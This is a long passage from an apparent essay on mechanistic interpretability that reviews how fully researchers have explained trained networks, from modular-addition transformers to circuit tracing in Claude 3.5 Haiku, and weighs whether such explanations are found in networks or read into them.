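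Beisbart's argument is about understanding the world, so it bears only indirectly on whether people can understand networks. Olah has written that understanding a model has to involve understanding the data it works on. If so, someone who fully explained the weather network would learn something about weather. Scientists seldom learn this way, which suggests that they have rarely explained such a network, but not that they can't. The obstacle Beisbart identifies is that scientists don't know enough about what the network contains, and he allows that they can learn more by investigating it further and using what they find to infer causes and mechanisms.

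## How much of real networks has been explained?

Researchers have tried to explain a few trained networks as completely as they can. Their explanations range from nearly complete, for a network that does one kind of addition, to partial, for individual answers from a commercial language model.

### Modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 3 + 5 = 1. The network adds modulo 113. It is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, with about 227,000 weights. Components called attention heads combine information about the two numbers, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result.

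The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the answers to those pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. By then an algorithm had gradually formed alongside the memorised answers, and further training removed them.

The algorithm has four steps, in which P is the modulus and k is a whole number:

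1. Place each number a on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Do this for several values of k, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

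We can work through 3 + 5 modulo 7 by hand. When k is 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. So 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of the number 1. In the third step, the answer c = 1 makes a + b − c equal to 7, so the angle is a whole number of turns for every k, and every cosine equals 1. All the other answers score lower:

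| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One value of k would be enough in principle, but with a large modulus the margin between the correct answer and the next best would be tiny. With k = 1 and a modulus of 113, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

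Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the polynomials, accuracy didn't change, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much higher, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

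The last result suggests that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise, at least for doing addition. Predicting this network's scores exactly would still require the missing 5%. Nanda and colleagues also didn't explain how the layer of neurons turns its inputs into its outputs, though they described both.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza, in a network with a slightly different design. This network adds modulo 59, and its attention is fixed, so it can't use attention to multiply sines and cosines together. Instead of adding the two angles, it averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the total angle. The neurons then double that angle, and the score for answer c becomes

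|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor at the front is the distance of the average from the centre. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 for the three values of k. The correct answer therefore scores 1.75 instead of 3, still well above the next best score, 0.22.

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza can't distinguish between sums of numbers that are opposite each other on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. For each individual circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.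 Some other networks placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves and used different methods.

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling of the angle by running every input through the neurons. Like the full trace, this shows that the step works but not why. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the reason. Each neuron in effect computes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

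∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once round the circle, from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ, and the values in the trained network are roughly evenly spaced, which makes the approximation a good one. Yip and colleagues used this account to put a meaningful limit on the neurons' error without trying all the inputs. They also found that it held in another 150 networks.

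Researchers still disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, studying all the neurons of one frequency together. They found that in both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in two dimensions and formed the disc that averaging produces, and they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as one method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information.

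Nearly three years after the first explanation, researchers were still revising their account of an intermediate step in one of the best-understood networks in the field. They agree about the circles, the handful of frequencies and the final sum of cosines. Their dispute shows how hard it is to establish that an explanation is faithful to the network. People can follow both accounts, so the dispute is not evidence that the network is unintelligible.

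How intelligible a network's method looks can depend on how we describe it. Earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seem to use every frequency, which suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to do so because the studies analysed the network as if it were adding. If we list the numbers in order as powers of a fixed base, only a few frequencies remain. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 4 by 5, we add the exponents to get 9, subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps, and find that 3³ is 6. The network similarly turns multiplication into addition on a circle.

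### Networks with fewer than 500 weights

Even networks much smaller than these can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

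The network for lists of two has 10 weights, and its task is to find the smaller number. ARC built a perfect version by hand, and it is easy to follow. After it reads x₀ and then x₁, one of its two neurons holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. Whichever neuron isn't zero shows which number is smaller. The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly out of balance, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC worked out this error rate from the weights, and it closely matched the rate in tests.

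ARC considers a network explained when someone can deduce its accuracy from its structure instead of measuring it on examples. It has two tests for such deductions. A deduction passes the more practical test if it gets at least as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up in bits everything surprising that has to be checked as part of the explanation or that remains unexplained. ARC counts an explanation as complete if this total is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to select the weights.

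For the 10-weight network, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits. The network behaves differently in six regions of possible inputs. Comparing two coefficients in four of the regions takes 4 bits, and confirming that they are almost equal in the other two takes about 22. ARC thinks the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation needed to train the network.

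The next network has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time on lists of three. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries among the weights, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less understands the network. ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten.

ARC could say what five of that network's 16 neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. ARC used features like these to handcraft a network that is right 99% of the time. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to anything in the handmade one. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons are densely connected, and the errors in ARC's approximations matter more as the neurons get more complex. In one test done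 outside ARC, removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so the unexplained ones are probably not just noise.

The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the 432-weight network, but it has a much better explanation, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Addition on a circle works the same way from any starting point, which allows a single formula to describe hundreds of neurons. Nobody has found a comparable regularity in the smaller network.

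ARC argues that fully understanding such networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That seems right, but explanatory optimism requires less than full understanding. A person could understand a strategy of comparing maximums without being able to deduce that it works 95.3% of the time.

### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied one ability of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights. When the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". It gave the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

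The researchers traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers found these heads by replacing parts of the model's activations with those from a similar sentence about three unrelated people and measuring how this changed the gap between the two names' scores.

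The researchers then tested the circuit by itself, setting every other head to its average activation over the sentences with unrelated names. The average gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of the gap. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the researchers understood. A simpler circuit, without some of the heads, came within 0.1 of the model's gap, although it was clearly less complete.

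The omitted heads included backups, which took over when the researchers disabled the heads that normally copy the name, so the gap shrank by only 5%. The full circuit includes eight of these backups but still failed the hardest test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should respond alike. The researchers searched for sets of heads that would break this match, and for some sets the circuit's gap differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

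The explanation did support a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, then repeating the other name, which is the right answer, should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence about that person, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

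They did not explain the model's layers of neurons, although disabling all of them after the first stops the model from doing the task. They also did not work out what determines where the heads in the second group attend, and they studied only the choice between two names, in sentences from 15 templates. On average, the model gave the correct name a probability of 49%, so about half the probability went to other words, most of which the explanation doesn't cover.

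### Circuit tracing

By 2025, researchers at Anthropic could trace individual answers in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's layers of neurons with a second network trained to imitate them. Its units, called features, are active only a few at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. For each prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer, remove the minor influences, and group similar features by hand.

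In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a replacement model with 30 million features. One prompt required naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step that people can understand.

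Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the estimate doesn't cover everything people ask the model. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The error nodes contain part of what is missing. The replacement doesn't imitate the model perfectly, so for each prompt the researchers calculate the difference between the two and add it to the graph. Adding the errors makes the combined system match the original model on that prompt however bad the imitation is, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. An error node is a list of numbers with no interpretation. It might contain thousands of unimportant inaccuracies or a crucial step that the features missed, and the graph doesn't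 show which.

The method also takes attention as given. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there. The study of GPT-2 explained attention heads but left out the layers of neurons.

An automated version of the method gives some idea of how much the error nodes and simplifications leave unexplained. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an average replacement score of 0.53 on two graphs about capitals, meaning that only about half of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed entirely through the features in the simplified graph. The average completeness score, which gives partial credit to partly explained paths, was 0.83. Questions about capitals are among the simplest that researchers have traced, so scores may be lower in ordinary use.

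Interventions are the best check on the graphs, but some of the results are weaker evidence than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on earlier features. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

### One algorithm or many heuristics?

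Arithmetic is a good test of whether a language model contains a short algorithm, because people already know short algorithms for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models instead use a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and each raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern. Together, these neurons account for most of the models' accuracy.

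Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, and another computed its last digit. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95.

Feucht and colleagues (2026) report a more orderly method in a related task. They found that questions about cyclic concepts, such as the months, were answered with base-10 addition rather than the modular addition one might expect. To find the month six months after August, a model that works this way would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding, because a model could use a bag of heuristics to carry out the addition step.

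Heuristics and algorithms are also less different than they sound. In the example modulo 7, the column for k = 1 gives the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 a score of 0.62, so by itself it only roughly favours numbers near 1. The network finds the right answer by adding several of these rough scores, much as a bag of heuristics does. But a single formula generates all the scores and shows why only the correct answer scores high in all of them.

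A long list of heuristics can also be an understandable explanation if most of them belong to a few types and combine in a simple way, such as by adding their effects. Someone who knows the types and how they combine understands how the model adds numbers, and can look up the heuristics for a particular sum. Nikankin and colleagues' account is close to this kind of explanation. It is less useful for predicting which sums the model will get wrong, because that depends on the details of the whole list. And if the heuristics changed one another's effects, as new rules can in Go, a person could understand every heuristic and still be unable to predict what the model would do.

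Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that this is pervasive in language models. It compares a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors reason well and others rely on superficial cues, but the jury has to return one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to each of a model's outputs, and different combinations of them may be enough for the same task. The backup heads in GPT-2 and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin both fit this description.

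On this view, finding a sound and intelligible mechanism in a model is only part of explaining its answer. Researchers also have to show that the mechanism controls the answer when other mechanisms compete with it. That makes explanations longer, but it doesn't make the individual mechanisms harder to understand.

### Large models in 2026

There is no accepted figure for how much of a large model's behaviour people can explain. A survey of the field by Barez and colleagues lists incompleteness, scalability and the evaluation of explanations among the open problems. The highest figure from 2026 is 60% to 80%, the share of variance that researchers recovered after translating activations into words. That figure describes a model's internal state at one point in the calculation, not its behaviour.

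Most of the work in circuit tracing is manual, so automation could let researchers examine many more answers. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label and group the features in 15 existing graphs and in graphs for simple questions about capitals. The results were useful, although the method ignored where in the prompt each feature was active and how the features influenced one another. Faster labelling wouldn't reduce the part of each graph that the error nodes hide. Researchers can also train sparse networks that are easier to read, but this doesn't explain the models that people already use.

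The fractions in the following table measure different things, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. For example, the figure for GPT-2 is the share of one score gap that a circuit preserves, while the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a share of prompts.

| System | Size | Task | Fraction explained | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network studied by Nanda and colleagues | About 227,000 weights | Addition modulo 113 | 95% of variance in output scores | Replacing or removing components |
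| Pizza network studied by Zhong and colleagues | One layer | Addition modulo 59 | About 99% of variance in output scores, one circle at a time | Comparing outputs with the formula |
| Smallest network analysed by ARC | 10 weights | Second largest of two numbers | All, by ARC's standard | Deducing accuracy from the weights |
| Medium network analysed by ARC | 32 weights | Second largest of three numbers | More or less all, in ARC's judgement | Deducing accuracy from the weights |
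| Largest network analysed by ARC | 432 weights | Second largest of ten numbers | 5 of 16 neurons | Analysing the weights, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |
| GPT-2 small | About 124 million weights | Choosing between two names | 87% of the gap between the names' scores | Disabling heads outside the circuit |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Varied prompts | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | Changing features and observing the answers |

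## Are the explanations found in the network or read into it?

A good fit supports an explanation only if the fit would have been worse for a wrong explanation or for a network with nothing to explain. Researchers have made this comparison for several popular methods and often found a smaller difference than they expected.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan in a way that was common at the time. They found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Such an analysis tests thousands of spots separately, and this one did not correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives when there is no real effect.

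*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. It is harder to dismiss a second result, which used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations. A probe on the random network could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

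This is possible because a random network still passes along information about its input. A word like "dreadful" affects the activations in a fairly consistent way, and the probe can learn to associate that pattern with bad reviews. The information comes from the text, and only the probe has learned to connect it to sentiment.

The proposed control is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network. With B copies, the p-value is

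(1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1),

so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. With 100 copies and 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did.

A tie with random networks means that this test can't distinguish a network that works out the sentiment from one that passes the words on, so the trained network may still represent sentiment. The choice of baseline also matters. One experiment used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. As a baseline, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual tokens. The embeddings alone accounted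 for about 45% of the variance in location, and after all the random layers the figure was still 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was much too large to be chance. So the network had learned some geography in its layers, but comparing them with guessing would have made it look like far more.

### Labels for random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction d_j, and the autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

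x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

with nearly all of the z values equal to zero. Researchers look at the texts in which an item is active and try to label it. There may be tens of thousands of items, so a language model usually writes the labels. To score a label, a language model uses it to guess where the item is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 items from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. The scores fell almost to chance only in a further control, which represented each word with new random numbers every time it occurred.

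Many of the labels for the random networks are probably true. If an item is active only on the word "Tuesday", then "Tuesday" is the right label for it. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. The average score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in their smaller models. Earlier studies had also found clear gaps between trained and random networks, in a one-layer language model and in networks for chess.

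Being able to label a high proportion of a network's parts is weak evidence for explanatory optimism. People can also label the parts of a network that has learned nothing, so labels alone don't show that people can understand what training added.

### Dictionaries that barely learned

Another control randomises the autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, to check whether autoencoders recovered the right ones. When some directions were much more common than others, four standard designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones, which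 is a problem for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

They then compared ordinary autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with deliberately weakened ones. In one weakened version, each dictionary direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point. Its labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. It did equally well at editing facts, a test in which researchers try to change the model's output so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

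This handicap still leaves a lot of room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its start. That is a high similarity because the activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

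Learning made more difference in the stricter versions, which are better controls. When the directions couldn't move at all, the explained variance was 0.58 instead of 0.85 in one design, and the editing score was about 0.6 instead of 0.73 in another. But even completely random directions matched the ordinary autoencoder on one common test, which picks the single dictionary item that best tracks a concept such as sentiment. With 73,728 items to choose from, some will track almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

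Chance also affects which features an ordinary autoencoder finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When two of these autoencoders each learned about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They concluded that such a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

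The disagreement may be partly superficial, because different sets of features can describe the same subspace. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual features vary between autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. If so, the subspace is a fact about the network, while the directions chosen within it, and their labels, come partly from the method.

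### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Some networks are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then return 1 if either is true.

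They ran every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output on its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons. They also worked in the other direction, taking two of the 56 algorithms on their list and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 places that passed a test by intervention.

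There are so many explanations partly because the task is simple. XOR has four possible inputs, so apart from a little noise each neuron takes at most four values. Reading a neuron as a gate means deciding which values count as 0 and which as 1, and often several choices are consistent with the rest of the circuit. Three choices at each of six neurons would give 729 readings. Training the network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

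But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

A simpler example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how rival explanations like these arise. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if we delete either neuron, so A alone looks like the whole explanation, and so does B alone. The circuit with both neurons also works, so three circuits fit the network's behavior perfectly.

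We can settle this by intervening on each part. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1. If only B mattered, it would have stayed 0. The same experiment on B shows that A isn't the only part that matters either. So the original test showed which parts can do the task alone, but not which parts the whole network uses. GPT-2's backup heads raise the same problem in a real model. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations, and the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed one kind of intervention test.

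### Matching any network to any algorithm

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers usually use a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They take the activations that supposedly encode a variable in one run, insert them into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. They normally allow only linear translations, which describe the same activations along different axes.

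Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test is empty. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some reversible translation makes them match perfectly. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce any output. Roughly, it works like this:

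1. Since the activations determine the input, the translation can work out what the input was.
2. From the input it can compute every variable of the algorithm and store each one separately.
3. After a swap, it can work out which output the algorithm would now give, and choose activations that make the rest of the network produce that output.

The translation has carried out the algorithm, while the network has merely delivered the answer.

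Similarly, if the key to a secret code can be as long as the message, any string of 20 letters can be decoded into any other, including a recipe or a line of poetry. So finding a meaningful message is evidence that it was in the text only if the key is much shorter than the message. For the same reason, a translation has to count towards an explanation's description length. Otherwise, all the explanation's complexity could be hidden in the translation.

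The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the GPT-2 study's task of choosing between two names and trained flexible translations for Pythia language models of several sizes. On test sentences, the translations matched a simple algorithm to models with random weights with 100% accuracy, and to small trained models that can't do the task with lower accuracy.

The accuracy of linear translations, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. This suggests that linear matches reveal something the network has learned. But networks may encode some things in non-linear ways, and researchers have no principled rule for how complicated a translation to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

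### Does the true explanation have to be unique?

These results do not rule out Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a trained network has a single ur-explanation, because the results concern how many explanations pass certain tests, and several can pass when only one is true. In the example of neurons A and B, three circuits pass the weaker test, but only the one with both neurons is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their view partly on what they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand.

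Someone who believes in a single true explanation still needs evidence that identifies it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between rival explanations partly by simplicity and other explanatory virtues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counters that simplicity can't decide between A and B, because the network treats them identically. In this example, simplicity also leads to a wrong explanation, because both of the simplest circuits are wrong. Simplicity is useful only for choosing among explanations that already predict the effects of interventions.

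There is some evidence that a network's algorithm can be found in the network rather than read into it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count duplicates. They built 100 networks for each procedure and compared the networks' representations, without using any description of the procedures. On a scale where 1 means that the comparison can't distinguish two groups of networks, different sorting procedures scored an average of 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting procedures scored 0.01. All 600 networks do the same task, so the difference comes from how they do it. But the researchers designed these networks to follow definite procedures, and networks produced by ordinary training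 may be less tidy.

Explanatory optimism is still right if a network has several faithful explanations and people can understand at least one of them. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with forces or with energies, and people understand both descriptions. The serious threat is a test so lenient that an understandable explanation would pass regardless of what the network was doing.

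### Two explanations of group multiplication

Rival explanations sometimes turn out to describe the same thing. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same result as doing a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. Two teams studied networks that had learned to combine these rearrangements and reached different conclusions about how the networks did it.

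Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks turn each rearrangement g into a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. The score for a candidate answer c is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. This score is highest when c is correct. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

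In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found neurons that respond to families of rearrangements called cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five cards that move the first card to third place form a coset. They presented this as a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had described, and as a warning about how hard it is to interpret even small networks.

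Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found that the neurons use a small set of directions that the matrices shuffle. For example, there could be five directions, one for each card. The matrix for a rearrangement then moves the directions in the same way that the rearrangement moves the cards, and all the matrices that send the first direction to the third belong to one coset. So a researcher who looks for either matrices or cosets will find them.

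Wu and colleagues also used the combined account to prove lower limits on the networks' accuracy, with a third of the work of trying every pair of inputs. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the two teams had each found part of a real structure, although the proof could not guarantee 95% accuracy for more than half of the networks.

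### Finding what one looks for

Researchers usually begin with a human concept, such as sentiment, truth or refusal, and ask where a network represents it. Probes need examples that people have labelled, and other methods need a list of concepts or a description of a personality trait. Sparse autoencoders don't start from labels, but researchers often judge them by how many of their features people or language models can label.

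Pierucci and colleagues argue that this produces a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics". The physicist Enrico Fermi wondered why nobody had seen any sign of aliens in such a vast universe. Networks likewise have an enormous range of possible representations, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues think this happens because the researchers' methods mostly look for familiar ones.

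This effect could be strong. Suppose that people could name only half of a network's representations, and that a method detects 90% of those but only 5% of the rest. About 95% of the representations it finds would then be ones people can name. We would also expect a high proportion if people could name nearly everything in the network, so a high proportion is weak evidence about what the network contains.

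Language models may also seem to use familiar concepts because they learn mostly from human writing. Researchers' tendency to report the concepts they understand doesn't show that the models also contain alien ones. To estimate what a method misses, researchers can take a random sample of the structures that affect a network's behaviour and report how many they could not describe. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts inside AlphaZero, but they kept only those they could teach to another AI, so their sample was not random.

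### From some features to all features

Even a reliable collection of examples may not be typical of the whole network. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made this objection in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith distinguished a weak claim, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. He thinks the evidence for the weak claim is now good. More examples of such features don't establish the strong claim, because researchers found the examples with methods that look for directions.

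A further assumption is that people can understand what each direction means in isolation. Smith's counterexample is a loop counter, the variable in a computer program that tracks how many times a step has been repeated. The counter has a simple job, but it needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who studied only the inputs for which it equals 3 might find nothing that they share. If networks contain variables like this, the usual method of labelling them from the texts that activate them will fail, even though someone who knew the whole procedure would understand the variables immediately.

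Smith also doubts that a longer list of features always improves understanding. If a network represents colour and shape separately, with three values for each, it needs six features to describe nine kinds of coloured shape. A large enough dictionary could instead list all nine combinations. Every label would be correct, but the list would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

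Some of a network's knowledge may not correspond to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a written rule, from tacit ones, which are only dispositions to behave in a certain way. A chess program might always move its knights legally because many small mechanisms together produce that behavior, even though no part of the program represents the rule about knights. Smith argues that if tacit representation is common, circuits are more fundamental than features, and researchers who collect features are looking for something that may not be there.

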